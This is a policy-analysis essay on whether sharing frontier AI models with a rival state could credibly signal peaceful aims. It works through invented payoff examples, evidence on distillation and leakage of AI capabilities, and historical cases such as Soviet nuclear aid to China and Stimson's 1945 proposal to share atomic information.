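The timing reply assumes that a state seeking hegemony will refuse to share if the lead it must give up is valuable enough. But Patell and Guest expect an aggressive state to accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so a potentially decisive lead may have the opposite effect.

They identify two difficulties that make the problem worse. The first, the *power-shift problem*, is that a rival sees how a state behaves while others can still punish it, but needs to know how the state would behave once they could not. The second is that penalties that matter today may become less effective. A large sum of money could become trivial to a state whose economy AI had transformed, and a dominant state might no longer care about its reputation abroad.

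The *type-shift problem* is that a state's aims may change after it sends the signal. Patell and Guest add that power itself may change them, so a rival may expect the state to become more aggressive as it gets closer to domination. A model shared in 2026 is better evidence about the leaders of 2026, who do not have a decisive advantage, than about what they or their successors would do with one.

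Whether the sunk-cost argument applies to sharing depends on what the sharer loses. In Patell and Guest's formal model, the sharer first spends an amount *m* on its signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the sharer obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive state that uses it gains *V* − *m*, where *V* is the value of domination. A larger *m* makes the state poorer but does not reduce *V* or the chance of obtaining the advantage. Sharing can reduce that chance, but the model leaves this out.

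Another example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose war would reduce either type's payoff by 10, and domination is worth 20 to a hegemony-seeker and nothing to a security-seeker. A state that sends no signal has a one-in-five chance of being attacked, and otherwise achieves domination if it wants to. Any of the signals below would prevent the attack, and each directly reduces either type's payoff by 1.

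| Choice | Result for a security-seeker | Result for a hegemony-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Send no signal | −2 | 14 |
| Spend money only | −1 | 19 |
| Share, keeping a 90% chance of domination | −1 | 17 |
| Share, keeping a 50% chance of domination | −1 | 9 |

The security-seeker and the hegemony-seeker would both spend the money, as Patell and Guest predict, and both would make the gift that barely affects the chance of domination. Only the security-seeker would make the gift that halves that chance. With these numbers, sharing distinguishes the two types when it leaves the hegemony-seeker less than a 75% chance of domination.

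This result depends on the risk of attack being low. If refusing to share meant certain war, a hegemony-seeker would expect a payoff of −10 from refusing and would share even if that ended its hopes of domination. The rival would then learn nothing about the sharer's aims, so Patell and Guest's conclusion would hold for sharing too, although the rival would still benefit from facing a smaller lead.

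An AI lead seems unlikely to make war between nuclear powers certain. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could not test such a complex strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, few leads would be decisive, and a rival would have less reason to risk a preventive war. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear of a decisive lead could still cause an attack.

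Sharing a single model that would leak in four months probably resembles the 90% case, since the sharer can soon be ahead again. Patell and Guest's argument therefore remains strong against one-off gifts, unless the model itself would have made the sharer's lead decisive within those four months. Their argument is weaker against a commitment to share every new model, which could reduce the chance of domination much further.

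Such a commitment has its own power-shift problem, because the sharer could stop sharing once it had a model that seemed likely to give it a decisive advantage. It might also share every model it released while keeping a better one secret. Patell and Guest note that ruling out undisclosed models could require intrusive checks, such as tracking large amounts of computing power to find secret data centres.

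One of their proposals could increase the penalty for breaking the promise. The sharer could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the sharer broke its promise, for example by missing a delivery. This might not deter a state that expected the withheld model to be worth more than the chips, or that thought it could take the chips back by force.

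A standing commitment to share works better if the leaders' aims change. Each delivery gives the rival new evidence about the current leaders' aims, much as Patell and Guest say continuing diplomacy can. A leader who later turned aggressive would also start with only a small lead. The commitment may not need to be permanent, because a rival that expects to catch up by other means needs reassurance only until it does.

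## What does a deliberate transfer contain that a leak does not?

The worked example assumes that an AI capability reaches the rival all at once, after T months. In practice, a capability has several layers, from the model's outputs to the know-how and computing power behind them, and these leak at different speeds. If the rival would need years to get some of them on its own, a full transfer gives up much more than the measured lags of a few months suggest.

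The speeds in the last column are rough judgements.

| Layer | Distillation | Stolen weights | Willing transfer | How soon the rival would have it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Many, until the developer blocks the accounts | Unlimited | Unlimited | Weeks after release |
| Weights | No, only a model trained to resemble the original | Yes | Yes | Unpredictable, since it depends on theft |
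| Training methods and data | Hints | Hints | Yes | Months to a year for methods |
| Engineering know-how | No | No | Yes, if the sharer sends people | Slowly, by hiring and by trial and error |
| Computing power | No | No | Yes, if the sharer supplies chips | Years |
| Later updates | Only by distilling again | Only by stealing again | Yes, if deliveries continue | Months after each update |

### What distilled copies lack

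A model's outputs leak quickly because copying the model does not take many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. How much of the original a copy retains depends on the copy's size and on the test. Epoch compares R1 with copies built on smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

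| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest copy | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Smallest copy | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half its science score. Someone who tested it only on MATH would think little was missing. Losses were also uneven in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), where a very small student model closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in summarising articles but only about a third in classifying them.

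Researchers have proposed several reasons for these shortfalls. Students may memorise patterns without learning the principle behind them. *Probing to Refine* (2026) gives the example of a distilled model that can work out 5 − 2 but fails on the reverse problem, 3 + 2. The teacher's ability also limits what the student can learn. The method in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) discards every problem that the teacher cannot solve, so the student learns nothing from the hardest ones. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes a third problem, the "Gap Curse", in which small students have more trouble imitating teachers as the teachers become more sophisticated, and may perform worse.

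Students may not learn the teacher's way of reasoning at all. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how models internally represent the same material. Models distilled from R1 resembled it less (correlation 0.32) than their base models did (0.39). The difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but there was no sign that distillation had brought the students closer to R1.

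A developer may be able to make its model harder to copy without making it less accurate. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teacher models with almost the same accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The briefer teacher's student scored 56.9%, while the other teacher's student scored 59.0%. The effect is small, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Anthropic is working on ways to make its models' outputs less useful to copiers.

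Just Security warns that distilled copies can also lose some of the original's safeguards. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary models. The distilled models also declined only 8% of questions about events after their training, which they couldn't have known about.

These experiments probably exaggerate what Moonshot or Z.ai misses. Most of the student models were small, while the leading Chinese developers train large models and add a lot of their own work. Epoch AI thinks they have to, because a model usually learns to reason well across many settings through its own trial and error. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

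The finished Chinese models are therefore a better guide. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of furniture assembly, which is about the same lag as in hacking and a longer one than on its general index. The lag varies by ability, but it isn't close to 18 months on any of these measures. If part of a capability takes that long to reach the rival, that part is probably something other than the finished model's performance.

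### What stolen weights leave out

A stolen copy of the weights soon becomes outdated. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that companies keep improving models after release, by training them further or giving them more time to work on a problem. The thief would have to steal each improvement or, if it was as skilled as Z.ai, make its own.

Training methods spread fairly quickly once others know they work. Epoch notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead, and others work out what it did and catch up. Even a rival that understood a new method immediately would need to train a model with it, which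 might take three months.

Engineering know-how spreads more slowly. Much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which experienced people use but cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Epoch observes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Whatever they learned from American companies did not spare them this trial and error.

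Computing power is the slowest layer to leak, because smugglers have to move every chip, whereas one stolen copy of a model's weights can serve any number of users. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%. Epoch thought in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Some computing power does leak. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had probably trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries.

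A shortage of chips also makes the other layers less useful to the rival. Suppose a training method needs ten times as much computing power as the rival has. A hegemony-seeker could hand it over and lose little, because the rival could not fully use it for years. The rival would have reason to be impressed only if the sharer also supplied the chips, or if the method worked well on a smaller scale.

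### The example with two speeds

Suppose 70% of a capability's value comes from layers the rival would get in 4 months, and 30% from layers that would take 18 months. These figures are invented, like the others in the example. A full transfer then gives up 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 18 = 8.2 months' worth of exclusive possession. As before, a month is worth 1 to a security-seeker and 4 to a hegemony-seeker.

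| What the sharer gives | Cost to a security-seeker (reward 12) | Cost to a hegemony-seeker (reward 20) | Who would share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-leaking layers only | 2.8 | 11.2 | Both |
| Slow-leaking layers only | 5.4 | 21.6 | Only the security-seeker |
| Everything | 8.2 | 32.8 | Only the security-seeker |

The objection holds for the fast-leaking layers but fails for a full transfer. This result does not depend closely on the 18-month figure. If the slow layers make up 30% of the value, a full transfer separates the two types whenever those layers would take about 7 to 31 months to arrive. If the slow layers would take 18 months, a full transfer separates the two types as long as those layers make up about 7% to 57% of the value.

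### How can the rival tell that nothing is missing?

A hegemony-seeker could hand over only the fast-leaking layers and call the transfer complete. If the rival believed it, the hegemony-seeker would gain 20 and lose 11.2. A security-seeker would be tempted too, because it would lose 2.8 from a partial transfer instead of 8.2 from a full one. The rival could discourage both by giving no trust if it notices that something is missing. With these numbers, if its chance of noticing is above about 45%, the security-seeker does best by giving everything and the hegemony-seeker by giving nothing.

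The rival can check some of what it receives. It can run the weights on its own tests and compare the answers with those of the public version. It can also follow the training instructions on a small scale and see whether they work. But no test of the transferred model can show whether the sharer has a better one.

Goldstein and Salib centre their argument on this problem. They reason that sharing a model with China would be "effectively free" because a model is computer code that anyone can copy endlessly. That is true of the copying, but the sharer still loses its lead. They acknowledge this loss when they write that peace requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world", which a security-seeker would hardly mind. But they doubt that a promise to exchange their best models would be enough, because either country could secretly develop a better one and share an inferior version.

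### Would a joint laboratory solve the problem?

The proposed remedy is for the United States and China to build the best model together. Teams such as OpenAI's and DeepSeek's would merge into one laboratory, backed by both governments' AI investment. The laboratory would train one model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

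A joint laboratory would transfer several of the layers that are slow to leak at the same time. Chinese researchers who had helped train the model would know its methods and data firsthand, and they would pick up tacit knowledge from their American colleagues. They would also have a good chance of noticing anything missing.

If the chips for running models are distributed like high-end computing power in general, splitting them equally would give the United States and its rival 44% of the world's total each, and the United States would lose 30 percentage points. A hegemony-seeker would hate to do this, but many security-seekers would probably refuse too.

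The joint laboratory would do less to rule out a secret model elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, accept that each country would worry that the other was racing in secret. They expect the most powerful systems to need industrial facilities too large to hide. They argue that the two governments would not have to monitor every model as long as both were confident that the joint laboratory had the best one.

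Further training weakens this answer. Each country could secretly improve its own version of the joint model, probably with much less computing power than building a new one would take. GLM-5.3 shows how much hacking ability a developer can add in this way. Chips meant for running the model could do some of the training, so their use might not look suspicious. The laboratory would therefore limit the size of a secret lead without ruling one out.

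Joining would still give the rival some evidence of a state's intentions. A state that committed its best researchers and most of its chips would have little left for a secret project, so a state seeking hegemony would be reluctant to do it. Sending second-rate researchers and keeping most of the chips would give the rival much less reason for trust.

### Soviet nuclear aid to China

The Soviet Union and China once belonged to a joint laboratory of this kind. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, describe how eleven socialist countries founded a nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, in March 1956. The Soviet Union paid half the cost and China a fifth, and every member had a right to the results. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese physicist, recalled that his Soviet colleagues explained whatever the Chinese did not know. Dubna trained many of the people who later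 worked on China's bomb. But Soviet weapons designers worked elsewhere, so China could learn little from the generous cooperation at Dubna about what Moscow was withholding.

A separate agreement, signed on 15 October 1957, covered help with weapons. Moscow promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles and help with a test site. The two countries were allies, and Shen and Xia argue that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was repaying Mao Zedong for political support. He was not trying to prove that the Soviet Union was harmless, but the case still shows how a government reacts to an incomplete transfer.

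Soviet aid to China had limits from the start. Soviet experts could explain only the bomb design of 1951, and each could discuss only the part he had worked on. Moscow sent R-2 missiles that had already left Soviet service. Some advisers were so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons research, concluded that the Soviets wanted "to keep a substantial distance ahead of us". Khrushchev later said he had kept no secrets from the Chinese, a claim Shen and Xia call an exaggeration.

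The Chinese could see that the transfer was incomplete because they worked with the equipment and the experts every day. Outsiders had much more trouble telling, and American analysts admitted in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) that they did not know enough about the kind and amount of Soviet aid. A rival would likewise learn more about whether an AI transfer is complete from its own engineers' work with the material than from spies or satellites.

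The teaching model of the bomb never arrived. Moscow first asked China to build a special storeroom for it, then objected that the storeroom was not secure enough. By one Russian account, the model waited in sealed railway cars for about half a year. Moscow finally refused in its *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June. The Soviet leaders wrote that the transfer could wreck talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. They added that China would need at least two years to produce material for a bomb and would have no use for the design until then.

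Beijing believed that Moscow had traded its ally's security for better relations with the enemy, even though, on that reasoning, withholding the design for two years would do China no harm. China named its bomb project "596" after the month of the refusal. In a statement of August 1963, quoted in Clemens's *Moscow and Arms Control* (1965), it called the refusal a "presentation gift" for Khrushchev's visit to President Eisenhower.

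In *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology (Abridged)*, Nie (1960) complained on 3 July of a Soviet "stranglehold" on key technology. He told Mao that Moscow was delaying or ignoring requests, even those covered by signed agreements, and that China could expect no help until the two countries settled their ideological quarrel. He advised that China stop pressing for what Moscow would not give, rely on itself and gather more scientific intelligence in capitalist countries. A rival that finds an AI transfer incomplete might similarly put more effort into theft, which would shorten the sharer's remaining lead.

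Moscow then withdrew its experts. *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party* (Khrushchev, 1960) put the number of Soviet specialists in China, in all fields, at about 1,500 on 18 July. By 23 August those in the nuclear industry had all left, taking important blueprints with them. Of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete by September, and nine others closed for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Half-finished plants were of limited use to Chinese engineers, who had not yet mastered the key technology and often had to restart projects from the beginning.

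American analysts judged in the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) that the experts' withdrawal had greatly slowed China's programme. But China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, little more than four years after they left.

Scholars disagree about how much Soviet aid contributed to China's nuclear program. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that such aid lets a country skip design stages and acquire tacit knowledge. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* replies that Soviet aid was so guarded that it hindered China in the longer term. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) credits China's success more to its own innovation and to cooperation than to imitation and theft, which Americans commonly believe were the main causes. Shen and Xia think that China could not have tested a bomb in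 1964 without the Soviet agreements. The growth in trained staff supports their view. By their account, China's main physics institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when a Soviet team arrived in 1957 and 6,000 when the team's leader left two and a half years later.

Moscow was holding back, as Beijing believed, but not necessarily because it wanted to dominate China. According to Shen and Xia, Khrushchev grew alarmed in 1958, when China shelled an island held by Taiwan without consulting him. He feared that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. A state seeking security might withhold a dangerous technology for the same reason. The quarrel had also begun before Moscow refused to supply the bomb, so the refusal may have confirmed China's distrust more than it created it.

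### The price of giving more

Khrushchev's fear suggests a loss that the worked example leaves out. A full transfer ends the sharer's exclusive possession, but it can also make the rival more dangerous. If that danger adds 4 to each type's loss, a security-seeker loses 12.2 from a full transfer, slightly more than the 12 it gains from being believed. It then refuses, as the hegemony-seeker does, so the rival learns nothing from the refusal.

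The sharer also cannot take back what it has taught. If it shares its methods and know-how, the rival can build its own next model sooner, so every later lead is likely to be shorter. This helps answer Patell and Guest's argument, because it reduces a hegemony-seeker's chance of domination for longer than sharing a single model would. But a security-seeker that is unsure of the rival's aims suffers the same lasting loss.

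A security-seeker could give up less by sharing only the slow-leaking layers and letting the rest leak. In the example, it would then give up 5.4 instead of 8.2, and a hegemony-seeker would still refuse, though only narrowly. The two sides could list what the sharer will deliver, such as a training method, a number of visiting engineers or a quantity of computing power. The rival could then check each item without having to prove that no better model exists. China knew that the sample bomb was missing because the 1957 agreement had promised one. That promise also gave China a grievance when Moscow changed its mind, so a security-seeker should list only what it expects to remain willing to deliver if relations get worse.

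## Does the sharer give up bargaining power?

A lead that will soon end can still be useful in a negotiation. If the United States has a hacking model that China would match in four months, it could offer the model now in return for lower tariffs or a limit on Chinese missiles. Once it gives the model away, it can no longer make that trade. The worked example includes only the lost months of sole access to the model, so it may understate what a hegemony-seeker gives up by sharing.

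### Selling a capability and threatening to withhold it

A leading state can bargain with a capability in two ways. It can hand the capability over in exchange for a concession, or it can keep it and use the rival's need for it as pressure, for example by refusing access until the rival backs down in a trade dispute.

A state that gives its model away forgoes either the value of keeping it or the value of the best concession on offer for it, whichever is larger. It doesn't forgo the sum of the two, because selling the model would also have ended its lead.

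By contrast, the sharer can use withholding the model as pressure only while it has exclusive possession, so this power is part of what each month of possession is worth. If the example's monthly values of 1 and 4 already include it, adding it again would count it twice.

If they leave out bargaining power, the four-month gift may reveal more than it seemed to. A hegemony-seeker gains 20 from being believed, so it would refuse to share if each of the four months were worth more than 5 to it. For that to happen, the power to withhold would have to add more than 1 a month for the hegemony-seeker. It would also have to add less than 2 for the security-seeker, or the security-seeker would refuse too. This is possible, because a state that wants to dominate its rival has more use for threats. But a threat to withhold something for four months is weak, because the rival can wait.

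### How much will the rival pay?

The rival's option of waiting also limits what the sharer can get in return. The rival will have the capability after T months anyway, so it will concede no more than early access is worth to it. Suppose early access is worth 3 a month to the rival. It would then concede at most 12 when T is 4, 6 when T is 2 and 3 when T is 1. It may insist on conceding less, since a sharer that rejects a low offer will soon have nothing to trade.

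American sales of AI chips to China show how little a seller may get. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips if they gave 15% of the revenue to the US Treasury. The American companies paid this money, so it was not a Chinese concession. In December the administration also approved sales of the more capable H200 chip. President Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and he had already secured a trade truce in October without offering chips.

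One explanation is that China had little reason to offer concessions for the chips. Carnegie notes that Beijing was determined to build its own AI supply chain long before the American restrictions, and The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) even says that China did not want the chips. But Chinese companies apparently did, since AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that they ordered more than 2 million H200s. Computing power is also the part of an AI capability that would take China longest to obtain by itself, so Washington should have been able to get significant concessions for it. Another possible explanation is that Washington did not ask for any.

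AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported chips to what Chinese manufacturers can already produce. The United States would then keep a fixed advantage, but it would be selling something close to what China already had, so it could expect little in return. Washington has not settled on a policy. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and thinks a middle path is more likely than either.

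The chip sales are also poor evidence that giving up leverage earns trust. Carnegie reports that Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, told the New York Times that "China's leaders can't believe their luck". Sullivan was guessing at their reaction, but if he was right, they attributed the sales to American carelessness and would have learned nothing from them about American aims.

### Which concessions would a hegemony-seeker miss?

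Suppose the sharer could sell the four-month capability for a concession, and that a sale, unlike a gift, earns it no trust. The table shows what each type of sharer loses by giving the capability away instead, using invented values for the concessions.

| Concession the rival would offer | Given up by a security-seeker (reward 12) | Given up by a hegemony-seeker (reward 20) | Who would give the capability freely? |
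|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | Both |
| Worth 10 to either type | 10 | 16 | Both |
| Worth 18 to either type | 18 | 18 | Only the hegemony-seeker |
| Worth 6 to a security-seeker and 24 to a hegemony-seeker | 6 | 24 | Only the security-seeker |

A concession worth 10 changes nothing, because the hegemony-seeker would rather keep the model than trade it for that, and would rather have the rival's trust than either. A concession worth 18 makes matters worse. The security-seeker now prefers to trade, because 18 is more than the 12 it gains from being believed, while the hegemony-seeker still gives the model away to gain 20. A rival that took the gift as a sign of good intentions would therefore be trusting the hegemony-seeker.

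Forgoing a sale is good evidence of peaceful aims only if the concession is worth more than 20 to a hegemony-seeker and less than 12 to a security-seeker. Money and market access are useful to almost any government, so they probably resemble the concessions in the second and third rows. A hegemony-seeker would care much more than a security-seeker about getting the rival to withdraw troops from a disputed region or scrap a weapon that protects it from attack.

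Those are the concessions a rival is least likely to make for four months of early access. If early access is worth at most 12 to the rival, it will not agree to a concession it thinks would hurt it by more than 12. The hegemony-seeker would have to value the concession at more than 1.6 times what the rival thinks it is losing. This could happen if the rival did not see how the concession would help the hegemony-seeker dominate it, but a suspicious rival is unlikely to overlook that.

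Faster leakage weakens this reply along with the others. If the price falls in proportion to T, the concession in the last row is worth 1.5 to a security-seeker and 6 to a hegemony-seeker for each month of early access. The security-seeker is then the only type that makes a gift when T is between about 3.3 and 8 months. When the sharer has nobody to sell to, that range is 5 to 12 months. Forgoing a sale therefore lets a four-month gift distinguish the two types. A two-month gift still doesn't distinguish them, and a security-seeker with a ten-month lead would now rather sell.

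### Trading knowledge for restraint

In the most developed model of such a trade, the state that receives AI knowledge agrees to restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, imagines two states researching AI, one of them some number of discoveries ahead. Each discovery brings an immediate benefit and has a small chance of being the breakthrough to "transformative AI". In every period after that breakthrough, the state that made it first gains and the other loses. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both.

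The two states can agree that the laggard will stop its research and that the leader will hand over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader misses a delivery or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and both states race. If the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

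Whether the deal holds can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one worked case, both states keep to it only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard is likely enough to win that it prefers to race. If the lead is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to share nothing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the stakes of winning are high and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing anyway.

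Offering the laggard knowledge in exchange for stopping its research can work when offering money would not. A laggard that stops research and receives only money falls further behind, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to deliver. Under other assumptions, though, Stafford and Trager find that only money works.

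The model leaves out leakage. In it, the laggard learns only from its own research and from the leader's deliveries, which always consist of older discoveries. A real rival can copy or steal older discoveries most easily, so China would have little reason to stop its research in exchange for knowledge it would have within months while continuing to race.

Even a successful trade of this kind would reveal little about the leader's intentions, because each state in the model already knows what the other wants. The results also suggest that a leader that badly wants to arrive first is more willing to share old discoveries, because the deal removes its competitor. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race in their worked case from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share, whatever the gap between the two states.

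Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only barred other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many of those states objected that they would get nothing in return for accepting permanent inferiority, and from 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to promise them peaceful nuclear technology. Some scholars doubt that this was a real bargain. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping the states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Others have found that civilian nuclear help makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons, which is a risk for anyone who offers a related technology in exchange for restraint.

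### Threatening China or offering it benefits

China may be less willing than those states to accept second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will reject any agreement on slowing AI that leaves it permanently behind. They recommended a joint laboratory in 2025, but now want both countries to slow down, and think the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get China to agree.

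The United States could give China a model and still put pressure on it by tightening limits on trade in chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls export controls the single biggest constraint on Chinese AI development. A sharer that hands over weights but keeps those controls gives up only a small part of its bargaining power, and its rival will know this.

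Threats may also confirm the suspicions that sharing is supposed to reduce. According to the Council, leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An official who thinks this way could see an American condition as a trap and an American gift as a sign of weakness. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. She wants governments to keep those talks separate from their economic disputes.

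Other proposals rely on rewards. Under *benefit-sharing*, a leading state would offer money, monitored access to its models or help with defence to states that joined an agreement on safe development or gave up their most dangerous projects. These benefits are attractive to offer because the leader can provide most of them without losing its lead and can stop providing many of them at any time. But a state seeking hegemony would also gladly offer them to get a rival to abandon its own AI programme. To reassure a rival that feared domination, the leader would probably have to hand over something that made the rival more powerful.

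Stafford and Trager suggest that an international body could manage such trades, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. If that body held the knowledge and delivered it on a fixed schedule, the leader would find it harder to take the rival's concession and then stop sharing.

### Does a gift with conditions still reassure?

Sharing a model can stop being convincing if the rival gives something in return. In the original example, a hegemony-seeker refuses to share a seven-month lead because it would lose 28 and gain only 20. Suppose the rival also makes a concession worth 10 to either type, and then trusts the sharer as much as it would have after a free gift. The hegemony-seeker now gains 30, which exceeds its loss of 28, so it shares. The rival has made a concession and can no longer tell which type it is dealing with.

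But a condition that also restricts the sharer can have the opposite effect. Suppose the four-month gift comes with an agreement that neither country will use such models to attack the other's networks. The agreement is worth 3 to a security-seeker, while a hegemony-seeker that had planned such attacks loses 6 by accepting it. The security-seeker becomes even more willing to share, but the hegemony-seeker refuses because it would give up 22 in total, more than the 20 it gains from being believed.

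The hegemony-seeker loses that 6 only if it expects to keep the agreement. If it can break the agreement unnoticed, the condition deters nothing.

### Stimson and the atomic monopoly

The United States faced a similar choice about the atomic bomb in 1945. Secretary of War Henry Stimson at first wanted major concessions in return for sharing it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he advised President Roosevelt in December 1944 to tell the Soviet Union nothing without a "real quid pro quo", such as a freer political system. By June 1945 he was also considering asking for a settlement over Eastern Europe, and in July he still wanted to make Soviet liberalisation a precondition for cooperation.

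He had abandoned this by 11 September. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* and its cover letter, Stimson (1945) wrote that the bomb could not serve as a "direct lever" for changing the Soviet system, because Moscow would resent the demand so much that the change would become less likely. In the terms of the worked example, he had been asking for a concession that would hurt the Soviet leaders far more than early access to the bomb could help them.

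Stimson expected the Soviet Union to learn how to make the bomb in four to twenty years. He thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners by then. He warned that if the United States kept negotiating about other matters with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow and Soviet scientists would work harder. He admitted that approaching the Soviets early meant gambling on their good faith and might help them get the bomb a little sooner.

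Stimson's proposal was also conditional, but the conditions applied to both sides. The United States would stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. They might also share later discoveries about peaceful uses. Stimson wanted Washington to propose this directly to Moscow before making any threats. Patterson supported the plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and pointed out that it did not include revealing how to build the weapon.

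The cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September. "The secret will give itself away", Stimson said, according to notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). He saw expected leakage as a reason to approach Moscow, while the objection to AI sharing treats it as a reason to dismiss the gesture. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the timing differs. The AI capabilities in question would leak soon, whereas a state that expected to lose its monopoly in four to twenty years still had a great deal to give up.

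Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson asked whether the United States should give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy and then relaxed until Japan attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying "a big stick", and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson also preferred to keep the secret. Truman replied that he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge and would not give away industrial methods.

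More of those present sided with Stimson, including Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson. In a memorandum to Truman, Acheson called secrecy futile and proposed a gradual exchange of information with inspections, but he advised against substantial new disclosures in the first approach. Julius Krug also agreed with Stimson but wanted to wait six months before deciding. John Snyder, who supported the delay, suggested using the issue to find out how far the United States could rely on other countries. Sharing would then have tested the receiver's intentions as well as showing the sharer's.

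Those who wanted to use the bomb as a bargaining tool preferred to reach a peace settlement before sharing information about it. *Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past digital archive, describes opponents of disclosure who wanted to postpone it until the victors had agreed on the post-war settlements. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that Secretary of State James Byrnes took the same position on 10 October. At that meeting, Navy Secretary James Forrestal asked whether the country was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

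Byrnes raised a more practical difficulty. According to the State Department minutes for 23 October, he said that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. American representatives could hardly travel around Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected worse in the Soviet Union. Stimson's plan would have shown Moscow that Washington was willing to stop making bombs, but without inspectors neither side could have confirmed that the other had stopped.

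The bomb turned out to be a poor bargaining tool. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Byrnes accepted a more cooperative plan by December, after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. When the foreign ministers met in Moscow that month, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviets had their own atomic project and their spies' reports, so they had good reason not to seem eager for a deal.

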